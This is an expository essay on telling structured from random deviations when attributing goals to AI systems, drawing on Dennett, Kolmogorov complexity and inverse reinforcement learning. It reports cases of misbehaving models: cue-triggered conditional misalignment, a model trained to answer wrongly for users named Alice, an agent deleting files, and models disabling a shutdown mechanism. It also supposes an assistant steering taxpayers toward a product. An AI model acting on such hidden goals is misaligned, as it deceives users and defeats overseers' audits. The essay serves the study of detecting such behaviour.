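# Telling Structured from Random Deviations When Attributing Goals to AI Systems

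## The behaviour that a goal leaves unexplained

To attribute a goal to an AI system is to explain its behaviour by what it is trying to bring about. People routinely explain each other's actions this way, for example by saying that someone went into a café and paid at the counter because they wanted coffee. Developers and safety researchers do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, because a correct attribution predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has tried yet. A goal attribution, such as "This assistant is trying to help its users", is a hypothesis that the system's pursuit of the stated goal explains its behaviour.

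No goal attributed to an AI system predicts every one of its actions. A *deviation* is a single action that the attributed goal does not predict, and the *residual* is all the behaviour that the goal leaves unexplained. The residual may be random, or it may follow a pattern, which may come from a different goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a formal version of goal attribution that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. In this version, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that it moves as we would expect if it were choosing the best route there. Goal-directedness is lowest for a mouse that wanders at random and highest for one that always takes the uniquely best step. Most real behaviour lies in between. Interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind that goes back to Daniel Dennett and Donald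 Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take "well" to mean accurately, over a wide range of circumstances, and without much calculation. They allow for some failures, since a slip of the tongue does not show that the speaker had no goal.

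Part of the residual arises because the hypothesis is brief. If we know a goal, we know where behaviour is heading but not most of the details. Dennett noted in *Real Patterns* (1991) that even when a chess player plainly wants to win, we can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves.

Another part of the unexplained behaviour comes from how language models produce text. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Sampling randomness* is the resulting variation between runs of the same prompt. A setting called *temperature* controls the draw. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the more likely tokens more strongly,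 and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

Even a good attribution can leave a large residual, as an experiment on beliefs shows. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per domain. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers about a case and used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, it accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation, which is a strong result for one number but leaves 10 to 40% unexplained.

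### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests, 500 in each of 20 classes such as translation, code review and tax questions. The goal attributed to it is helpfulness. In 100 cases the assistant does something that helpfulness does not predict, so the goal's overall score is 99%.

In World A the deviations are scattered, with about 5 in each class. In World B all 100 are in the tax questions, where the deviation rate is 20%, and the other 19 classes have none. The score is the same in both worlds, but "helpful, with 1% noise" is a fair description only of World A. A better description of World B is "helpful, except in one kind of case".

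The difference matters when the mix of requests changes. If tax questions grow from a twentieth of the traffic to half, the assistant in World A still deviates 1% of the time, but the one in World B deviates 10% of the time. A firm that deploys the World B assistant only for tax advice will see it deviate 20% of the time.

World A has a *random residual*, meaning that no available feature of the situation predicts the deviations better than their overall rate does. World B has a *structured residual*, meaning that some rule or feature (here, the class) does predict them better. Whether a residual counts as random depends on which features are available, since deviations that spread evenly over 20 classes may still cluster on something nobody recorded, such as the length of the conversation. A random residual is also different from sampling randomness. In World B, chance may decide which 100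 of the 500 tax questions go wrong, but the residual is still structured because the policy gives deviations a 20% chance in one class and zero in every other.

World B is invented, but researchers have built models much like it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training set-ups that produce models with 0% misaligned behaviour on standard evaluations, but which misbehave again when the prompt contains certain cues. According to the paper, when a few bad examples are mixed into a large amount of harmless training data, features of those examples can become triggers. This is worse than the tax example, because a standard evaluation without the cue reveals no deviations to examine.

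### The statistical vocabulary

A *null hypothesis* is the supposition that a test tries to refute. For the assistant it would be that every request carries the same 1% chance of a deviation, whatever its class. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Chance does not deal out exactly 5 deviations to each class; under this null hypothesis most classes would have between 1 and 9, and among 20 classes one with 9 would be nothing unusual. All 100 in a single class is another matter. The p-value for that is smaller than one divided by a 1 with a hundred zeros. (A p-value is not the probability that the deviations are random, although people often read it so.)

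The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data, so two hypotheses can be compared directly by their likelihoods. Each deviation on a tax question has probability 0.01 under "1% noise everywhere" and 0.20 under "20% on tax questions, none elsewhere", so it favours the second hypothesis by a factor of twenty. Each tax question without a deviation slightly favours the first hypothesis, because its probability is 0.99 under the first and 0.80 under the second.

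Surprise can be measured in *bits*, the unit of information. One toss of a fair coin yields one bit, and an event of probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits. A deviation yields about 6.6 bits if the observer gave it a probability of 1%, but only about 2.3 bits if the observer gave it a probability of 20%.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If an auditor in World B samples 100 of the 10,000 requests at random, the sample will contain one deviation on average, and about three in four such samples will contain one or none. A cluster needs at least two deviations, so no test for clustering on a sample of this size can have a power much above 26%. Finding no sign of structure in such a sample is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

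### Three explanations of a deviation

The assistant may have deviated by chance, because its policy gave a bad answer a small probability and that answer happened to be sampled. It may instead have made a systematic mistake, which comes from a gap in ability or a false belief. For example, it may never have learned how to handle a certain deduction, or it may assume that every user lives in the same country. Or it may have a second, competing goal that would explain the deviations, such as steering taxpayers towards a particular product.

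*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI systems will fail by pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. A systematic mistake is a third kind of failure. Structure in an assistant's deviations rules out chance as the explanation for where they fall, but because mistakes can also be systematic, it doesn't show that the assistant is pursuing a goal. If the deviations cluster on tax questions, the assistant may be pursuing an unintended goal when it answers them, or it may be bad at tax questions.

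Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, have an example with as much structure as anyone could ask for. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) they cite a model that earlier researchers had trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The name predicts the deviations, yet the model is probably just executing a trained response, and not trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular. (Whether to call such a reflex a mistake is partly a matter of taste. It is a regularity without a further aim, so it belongs on that side of the line.)

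The same problem arises with behaviour that nobody planted. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, considers a coding agent that deletes files it should have left alone. The agent may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions, and the study acknowledges that the boundary is "inherently blurred". *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such events, classes an action as misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The essay then collects ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This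 looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which instruction took precedence. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction did.

Some deviations are hard to interpret even after careful analysis. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in several ways with identical payoffs, and found that weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. This pattern is clearly structured, but it could reflect either a failure to see that the problems are equivalent or risk aversion, which is a preference. Smolin and Wilder decline to say which. False beliefs add another difficulty. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an observer who does not know what a system believes about the world can only partly determine its future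 actions, even assuming it is competent, because the best action depends on those beliefs. A deviation that looks like disloyalty may therefore be the right action given what the system believes.

Gaps in ability are easier to check, in principle. Everitt and colleagues, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard describe, first estimate what an agent can do in controlled settings and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have done. If an assistant passes a tax examination and still gives bad tax advice, lack of ability no longer explains the bad advice. Other tests separate a mistake from a goal by changing the situation and observing whether the behaviour changes with it.

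There is also no obvious way to count goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one would distinguish an agent that wants to win a tennis match from one that wants to win it by a certain margin, and doubt that this can be done in general. World B has the same ambiguity. The assistant can be described as having a single goal with a built-in exception, or as having the goal of helpfulness plus a second goal that sometimes takes over on tax questions. Both descriptions can fit its behaviour on the 20 classes equally well. They make different predictions only for some new kind of request that the second goal would affect but the narrow exception would not cover.

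A competing goal may be visible in a system's behaviour only rarely. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because being helpful may serve a system's misaligned objectives. Such a system would be helpful nearly everywhere, so its overall score would look like both World A's and World B's.

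### Dennett's rows of dots

Dennett asked what it means for a pattern to be present in data that do not quite fit it. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars, and he called this pattern "bar code". A program then added a different amount of noise to each frame, ranging from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F (Brons 2019, *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*). The bars are almost perfect in frame D and still obvious in frame A, at 25% noise, but frame F looks like static. Although the same program produced frame F, Dennett was unwilling to speak of a pattern there that no one could discern. He counted a pattern as real if the data could be compressed, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, which takes 900 bits for each frame.

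He went on to describe frame A in three ways. The first gives the bar code and lists every exception. The second, "bar code with 25% noise", gives the amount of noise but not its location. The third is just "bar code", for anyone willing to accept the errors. Frames A and C are the same pattern under the second description, although they differ dot by dot. "Helpful, with 1% noise" is the same kind of description, and World A and World B are also the same under it. Omitting the location of the noise loses nothing when a program has scrambled the dots at random, but the location of an assistant's noise may be the most important fact about it.

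Dennett illustrated this possibility with two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for a high error rate. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he budgets for only 5% errors, but his calculations are much harder. Both get rich, and Dennett held that neither need be wrong. The choice between their approaches, in his view, depends on practical matters such as how dangerous errors are.

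If the bet moves to World B, Jones expects 1% deviations everywhere, while Brown expects 20% on tax questions. Asked for the likeliest outcome of any single request, both answer "helpful", even for tax questions, and both are right 99% of the time, so this kind of accuracy cannot distinguish them. But suppose Jones offers odds of 99 to 1 against a deviation, which he considers fair, and Brown stakes one dollar on each of the 500 tax questions. Brown loses 400 dollars and wins 9,900, for a net gain of 9,500. A test for structure therefore has to use the probabilities assigned to each class of request, rather than the number of correct guesses.

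Dennett extended the idea from dots to minds with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one exact rule. A large enough configuration could work as a chess computer. An observer could predict it perfectly by working out every cell, which would take enormous work, or could ask what a good player would do next, which is quick but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Nothing in the grid is random. The errors arise because the program may play imperfectly or stray debris may break the machine, and the observer has chosen a description that leaves out these possibilities. A language model at temperature 0 is much the same, because its behaviour still deviates from the goal attributed to it even without random sampling.

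Brons distinguishes two senses of "noise". It can mean a disturbance of a signal that was once clean, or something present from the start, like the hiss on a recording that never had a clean original. Dennett's argument depends on the second sense. Language models have both kinds. The random draw disturbs probabilities that have already been computed, but there was never a pure "helpful policy" for the rest of the unexplained behaviour to disturb.

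Jones and Brown now each have a reading of a woman named Ella. The readings agree on most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones may put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Both readings may predict well over the long run, and Dennett's most contested claim is that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them gives her real beliefs. His case assumes that there is no pattern in each side's successes from which the other could learn, so it doesn't give developers a general licence to write off the occasional alarming action. In World B there is such a pattern, and Jones can find it by sorting his losses by class. Dennett also thought that some readings can't be saved. Someone who insists that Ella did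 not believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, is defending a hypothesis that has already failed. So is a defender of the helpful assistant who needs a new false belief to explain each of the hundred deviations.

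## Theory of randomness: why noise depends on the description

To apply Dennett's compression test to an assistant's deviations, we need a definition of "description" and a way to measure its length. In the mid-1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed defining a description as a computer program that prints the data and then stops. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest such program.

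Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, compares two strings of thirty digits. The first is "01" repeated fifteen times, which a short loop can print. The second, 011010010110101111010101000101, follows no evident rule, so a program that prints it probably has to contain the whole string. Probability alone can't distinguish the two, because thirty tosses of a fair coin are exactly as likely to produce one as the other.

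*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recounts early attempts to define randomness for a single sequence, which required a random sequence to pass every statistical test. No sequence does, because any sequence y fails the test "differs from y", which almost every sequence passes. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved this problem by allowing only tests that a computer can carry out. An infinite sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if there is a constant c such that, for every n, the first n digits have a complexity of at least n − c. In other words, no program can shorten any opening stretch by more than c bits. Equivalently, no gambler can exploit the sequence to make a profit. Brown's bets on the tax questions were a test of this kind, and the deviations in World B failed it, since he won 9,500 dollars from Jones.

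For a string x of n binary digits, the shortfall n − K(x) can serve as a test statistic. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings have no short program. If fair coin tosses produced the string, the chance of a shortfall of c bits or more is below 2⁻ᶜ. A shortfall of at least 20 bits would occur by chance less than once in a million strings.

### A rule and its exceptions, in bits

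We can write the assistant's record as a string of 10,000 digits, with a 1 for each deviation and a 0 for every other request. A *two-part code* describes such a string by stating a rule and then listing the exceptions. If the rule is "helpful, with 100 exceptions", the list has to identify which 100 of the 10,000 requests were deviations. That takes about 803 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 requests from 10,000.

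In World B all 100 deviations are tax questions. If the rule includes this fact, the list only has to pick out 100 requests from 500, which takes about 356 bits. This saves 447 bits, but the rule is longer because it has to name a class. Naming one class out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If the auditor were considering a million candidate classes, it would take 20 bits. These extra bits do the same job as the correction statisticians make when they search many features for one that fits. The longer rule still saves 443 or 427 bits overall.

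A suspiciously even spread would also count as structure. If each class had exactly 5 deviations, encoding that fact would shorten the list to about 758 bits, a saving of 45 bits. Such an even spread would occur by chance in fewer than one in a trillion records.

These sums assume that the reader of the description already has the requests and their classes. The *conditional complexity* K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input, makes this assumption explicit. Without the requests or their classes, describing the same 100 deviations would probably take the full 803 bits again.

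### The choice of programming language

Program length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the string. The constant is roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. Someone could design a language in which a single command prints the World A deviations, which would make them look simple. But a translator for that language would have to contain the list of deviations, so the constant would be around 800 bits. Designing such a language requires seeing the deviations first, so an auditor can prevent this by fixing the language in advance.

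Theorists usually ignore the constant because it doesn't grow with the data, but when deviations are few, it can determine whether they count as noise. Suppose there are only three, all on tax questions. Restricting the list to tax questions saves 13 bits, or just under 9 after subtracting the bits needed to name one class out of 20. If the rule must instead be picked from a million candidates, naming it takes 7 bits more than it saves. A clumsier language might have no short code for the classes, and spelling out "only tax questions" at 8 bits per character takes 144 bits. The rule would then need about 33 deviations to break even, though with 100 it would still be well worth stating. An auditor with three deviations therefore can't say whether they are noise without also defending the choice of language, which hardly needs mentioning when there are 100.

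### Typical under one model, structured under another

In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed to rebuild statistics on this basis, without any assumptions about probability. In his version, a model is a finite set of strings, and it explains the data if the data are a typical member of the set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out the proposal in full in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. They begin with 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all come up 0. They argue that a method that names a fair coin as the source is bad, even though its answer is correct, because the data are far from typical of a fair coin. The same is true of the string 0101...01, even though half its digits are zeros and half are ones.

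The *randomness deficiency* of a string x in a set S measures how untypical x is:

δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S)

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set by its position in a list of the members. The second is the fewest bits needed to describe x to someone who knows the set. If the two are nearly equal, x has no distinguishing feature that would allow a much shorter description. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that x then has every simple property that nearly all members of the set share, so the difference between the two terms can replace many separate tests.

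In the World B record, all 100 deviations are on tax questions. Picking this record out by position from the set of all records with 100 deviations takes 803 bits, but a description that uses the tax pattern takes only about 360. The deficiency is about 443 bits, so the record is plainly structured relative to that set. Relative to the set of all records with 100 deviations on tax questions, the same record has a deficiency close to zero and is typical noise, provided that the deviations are spread among the tax questions only by chance.

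Fit alone is too easy to achieve, though, because any record is a perfectly typical member of the set that contains only that record. The model's complexity has to count as well, and Kolmogorov's *structure function* takes it into account. For each number of bits α, the function gives the smallest log₂|S| among the sets S that contain the record x and that a program of at most α bits can describe. For the World B record, its values are roughly as follows, leaving out the constant.

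| Rule | Bits to state the rule | Bits to list what remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 deviations, anywhere | 13 | 803 |
| 100 deviations, all on tax questions | 18 | 356 |
| Every deviation, one by one | 374 | 0 |

Going from the second row to the third adds 5 bits to the rule and removes 447 bits from the list. After that, each bit added to the rule removes only one bit from the list, so the total stays at 374. A rule that mentions particular deviations has only moved noise from the list into the rule, which statisticians call overfitting. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the simplest model that achieves the lowest total as the meaningful information in the data and the rest as noise. That model is the third row for World B and the second row for World A, where naming a class wouldn't lower the total.

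Kolmogorov wrote only a few lines about this function, in a 1974 abstract, but they draw a useful distinction between two senses of randomness. A string that lacks a simple definition is random only "in a negative sense". It is random in a positive sense if some simple model accounts for it and, beyond that model, each bit added to the rule shortens the list by just one bit. The first condition resembles an auditor's failure to find a rule for the residual. To meet the second, the auditor needs a good model of the residual and evidence that no other model improves on it.

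That evidence is hard to get, because the structure function can have almost any shape. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that for some data the total stays high as longer rules are permitted, then drops sharply when the limit on length rises slightly. An auditor who has tried every rule of up to 50 bits without success can't infer that every 60-bit rule will fail too.

### What no computation can certify

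Anyone can check a short rule by running it, listing its exceptions, and comparing the total length in bits of the rule and exceptions with the length of the plain list. Proving that no short rule exists would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can determine which. An auditor can run all of them in parallel, one step at a time, and keep the shortest description found so far. The resulting estimate of the complexity can only fall, and the auditor never knows whether it has reached the minimum.

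Gregory Chaitin turned this into a theorem in 1974. For any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, although nearly all long strings do. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for some very large L. Then a program could go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some string's complexity exceeds L, and print that string. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits. It would therefore be much shorter than L bits, yet it would print a string that supposedly has no program that short.

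According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. The list in the assistant's record is about 800 bits, which may be below that limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the list has no structure. But a brute-force proof would have to settle the behaviour of about 2⁸⁰⁰ programs, so in practice an auditor can prove that a residual has structure but not that it has none.

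Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that no algorithm can produce estimates that steadily approach the randomness deficiency of the best model, from above or from below. They also show that the models giving the shortest two-part code at a given level of complexity are, up to a small error, the ones that fit best. The error grows with the logarithm of the length of the data, which again makes the theory unreliable for a handful of deviations. An auditor who keeps shortening the description will therefore end up near the best explanation, but will never have a measure of how much structure is still missing.

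### Observers with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that needs a billion years to print the data still counts as a description. Cryptographers have a notion of randomness that suits real observers better. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed of k digits into a much longer string of n digits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) The output has low complexity, because the seed and the generator's code are enough to reproduce it, but it looks like noise to anyone without the seed. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

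Language models normally pick each token with a random draw of this kind. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a widely used software library, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Someone with the model, the prompt and the seed could in principle reproduce every draw, so the draws are random only to observers who lack the seed.

A pattern in deviations could be hidden in the same way. For example, an assistant could deviate whenever scrambling the prompt with a secret key gives one particular result, which happens for 1% of prompts. Its deviations would follow an exact rule, but they would be scattered over every class and would not correlate with any feature that an outsider could compute. A black-box test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, can therefore show at most that a residual looks random to an observer with the tester's information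 and computing power.

Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure such a limited observer can find, using a two-part code with a time limit. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within time T, and pick the one that minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the number of remaining bits is the *time-bounded entropy*. They prove that, for an observer limited to efficient computation, the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator has almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost constant epiplexity, even though the generator received only k random digits as input.

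Their experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off. Each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight binary digits specify a whole rule. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models on 100 million tokens to predict the last row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly, but made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly on rule 54 for as long as training continued, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are deterministic, so an observer who applied the rule 48 times would make no errors. Rule 30's output was therefore noise only for predictors like these models.

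Epiplexity is difficult to measure because nobody can search all programs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it with neural networks. Their quick estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and the level at which the curve ends. This area is small both for random data, where the error never falls, and for simple data, where it falls at once. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods tend to agree on which datasets have more structure, so the rankings are more reliable than the figures. When observers have more computing power, epiplexity typically rises and entropy falls, because they find regularities in what had looked like noise.

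A high epiplexity means only that there is a lot of structure to learn, but the structure that matters most to an auditor may be tiny. For example, "deviates on tax questions" takes a few bits to state, and a competing goal might too.

### Infinitely many patterns

If noise depends on the description, any description may be as good as any other. The philosopher James McAllister has defended a similar view for more than twenty years. In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), he argued that nobody can compress raw empirical data, because each data point depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern. In this view, a scientific law picks out a pattern that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise.

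McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that a dataset can be split into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, because one can subtract any pattern from the data and call the remainder noise. Oceanographers, for example, separate sea-level measurements into an ellipsoid caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity (the sea stands some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka), and local differences caused by tides, currents and winds. Those who study the ellipsoid treat the rest as noise. McAllister holds that because the world produced the whole dataset, it must also have produced every component, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

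McAllister rejects both of the tests Dennett offered for telling real patterns from bogus ones, prediction and compression. Against prediction, McAllister argues that a pattern that fits new data worse than old data is still present in the new data, only with more noise, and that any cut-off for acceptable noise would be arbitrary. Against compression, the argument is that a genuine cause may leave a pattern that gives the shortest description of one dataset, but if everything else that affects the measurements changes, a spurious pattern may give the shortest description of the next. By the compression test, the same effect would then count as real in one dataset and unreal in the other.

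In 2005, Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe disputed the earlier claim that empirical data are incompressible. As Wheeler recounts, they pointed to dozens if not hundreds of papers that compress such data by the *minimum message length* method, in fields from psychiatry and protein structure to wildfire prediction. The method is a two-part code that fits a curve and then records how far each data point lies from it. McAllister objected that an infinite dataset requires an infinite list of distances, so the code doesn't make the data any shorter. Wheeler replies that nobody has established that the universe contains infinite data, and that a law can be part of the best compression however long the list is.

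McAllister's critics are right on this point, at least about records like the assistant's. Even World A's record shrinks from 10,000 bits to little more than 800, because deviations are rare. The objection about infinite data doesn't change this, because we can compare bits per request. In World B, "1% noise everywhere" takes 0.081 bits per request and "20% on tax questions, none elsewhere" takes 0.036, however long the record becomes.

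Compression can also pick the correct description out of several that fit. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) simulated noisy choices between lotteries according to two economic theories with two adjustable parameters each. When the simpler theory, expected utility, had generated the data, two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters identified it 48% of the time, no better than chance. The other theory is more flexible and often fitted the noise better. A criterion based on description length, which penalises this flexibility, was right 99% of the time. Cueva also reanalysed people's choices in a cooperation experiment. The best theory without a noise term predicted many choices correctly, yet describing the data with it took more space than describing them without it. Only the versions that allowed for random fluctuations in preference compressed the data.

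McAllister's argument from changed surroundings is stronger. It shows that the shortest description needn't mention every real cause. If a competing goal affects three requests out of 10,000, describing it may take more bits than it saves, in which case the shortest description leaves its effects as noise even though the goal is real. An incompressible residual is therefore weak evidence that no second goal is present, especially when there are few deviations.

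But some of these infinitely many splits are more useful than others. Suppose someone picks 10,000 binary digits by coin toss and calls them the pattern in the assistant's record. Stating the pattern takes 10,000 bits, and correcting it takes about 10,000 more, because it is wrong about half the time. The result is twice as long as the record and predicts nothing about the next request. Nearly all of McAllister's patterns are like this. McAllister accepts that scientists choose among patterns on practical grounds and denies only that we can learn what is real from such grounds. A developer who wants to predict where an assistant will deviate next doesn't need to settle which patterns are real.

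Tyler Millhouse agrees with McAllister that compressibility isn't enough, but concludes that the test should be stricter. The Santa Fe Institute's account of Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that seemed to track the perspectives of other people. The model of the salmon's mind may be simple, but getting from the raw measurements to the model takes a great deal of interpretation. Millhouse's criterion also counts this interpretation, so the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The same criterion works against the defender of the helpful assistant who needs a new false belief for each deviation, because that interpretation is at least as long as the list of exceptions it was supposed to replace.

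### Whether "relative" means "arbitrary"

Whether a residual is random depends on the features, description language and computing power available to the observer. Once these are fixed, the randomness deficiency has a definite value, even if nobody can compute it. In World B, Jones and Brown can still compare the lengths of their descriptions and see that Brown's is hundreds of bits shorter.

The way the observer writes the data down also matters little. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that applying a computable, reversible relabelling of all possible strings to the data changes the structure function by no more than about the length of the relabelling program. An auditor who swaps the zeros and ones, or stores the requests in reverse order, will find the same structure with almost the same description length. The theorem doesn't cover replacing the data with the shortest program that prints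 them, an apparent exception that Osamu Watanabe suggested and Vereshchagin and Vitányi discuss. All the structure seems to vanish in this case because the program is incompressible. But no computer can carry out this replacement in general, and it isn't a relabelling of all strings, since most strings are not the shortest program for anything.

The auditor still has to choose which features to record and how much computation to use, and these choices can legitimately change the verdict. McAllister describes astrophysicists who for decades dismissed the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their recordings of starlight, because they were studying stars. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin went back to the same recordings to find out how ozone levels had varied over the twentieth century. Both uses of the data were correct. An auditor who reports that an assistant's deviations are random should also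 say which features the search covered.

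## Theory of goal inference: what a noise term can hide

A description of where an assistant deviates, however short, describes only behaviour. To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer also needs a theory of how goals produce actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that studies this step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts from the policy, or a sample of its actions, and tries to infer which reward function the agent is pursuing.

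Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two difficulties. The first, ambiguity, is that several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so even perfect data may not identify the goal. The second, misspecification, is that the observer has to assume some relation between reward and policy, and this assumption will be at least slightly wrong for any real agent. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best action, but then a single deviation refutes the attributed goal. Most researchers therefore add a noise model, the part of the hypothesis that specifies how the agent's actions may deviate from the best ones for its goal.

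The usual choice is the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of an action a rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = e^(β·Q(a)) / Σ e^(β·Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and acts well afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best action. When β is positive, the agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. Once the values are fixed, each choice is an independent random draw.

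### One beta for two worlds

Suppose that on every request the assistant chooses between a helpful answer worth 1 and an unhelpful one worth 0. The odds in favour of the helpful answer are then e^β to 1. A deviation rate of 1% means odds of 99 to 1, so β = ln 99, or about 4.6. World A and World B both have 100 deviations in 10,000 requests, so both give a β of 4.6. The model also fits both records equally well, encoding each in about 808 bits, because the calculation uses only the number of deviations and not where they fall. The noise term therefore hides the pattern in World B, which shortened a two-part code by more than 400 bits.

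An auditor can recover the pattern by fitting each class separately, but the fit doesn't show what causes it. On tax questions the odds are only 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value must equal ln 4, or about 1.4. The fit can't determine either factor separately. Perhaps the assistant values helpfulness on tax questions as much as anywhere but is unreliable there, with a β of 1.4 and a difference of 1. Or β may be 4.6 and the difference only 0.3, because the assistant places less value on helpfulness there. A competing goal could also reduce the difference from 1 to 0.3 if it favours the unhelpful answer by 0.7, for example because that answer steers the taxpayer towards a product. All three explanations predict a deviation rate of 20%.

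### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is not limited to the Boltzmann model. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the agent's entire policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, returns exactly that policy.

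Every reward function can produce the observed policy when paired with some planner, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this planner indifferent. It works even with a reward of zero for everything, in which case the agent wants nothing and simply has these habits. A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, produces the same policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. This agent wants to do exactly what it does. If we negate the reward and have the planner choose the lowest immediate reward instead, the policy is still the same, but the agent hates everything it does and picks the worst action every time.

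These pairs are absurd, but they show that the data don't even determine which actions are deviations until the observer assumes something about the planner. If each of the 10,000 requests to the assistant is a separate situation, then under the greedy pair the assistant wanted to give the 100 bad answers as well as the 9,900 helpful ones, so it never deviated. Under the reversed pair, all 10,000 answers were mistakes.

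A natural reply is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and show why this doesn't help:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function. This takes one short instruction and produces the policy.
3. Build the greedy pair from the policy, by writing a 1 for each action the policy takes and a 0 for every other action, and adding the instruction "take the maximum". This also takes only a few short instructions.

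The greedy pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. The same is true of the indifferent pair and the pair in which the agent hates what it does, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out any of the three.

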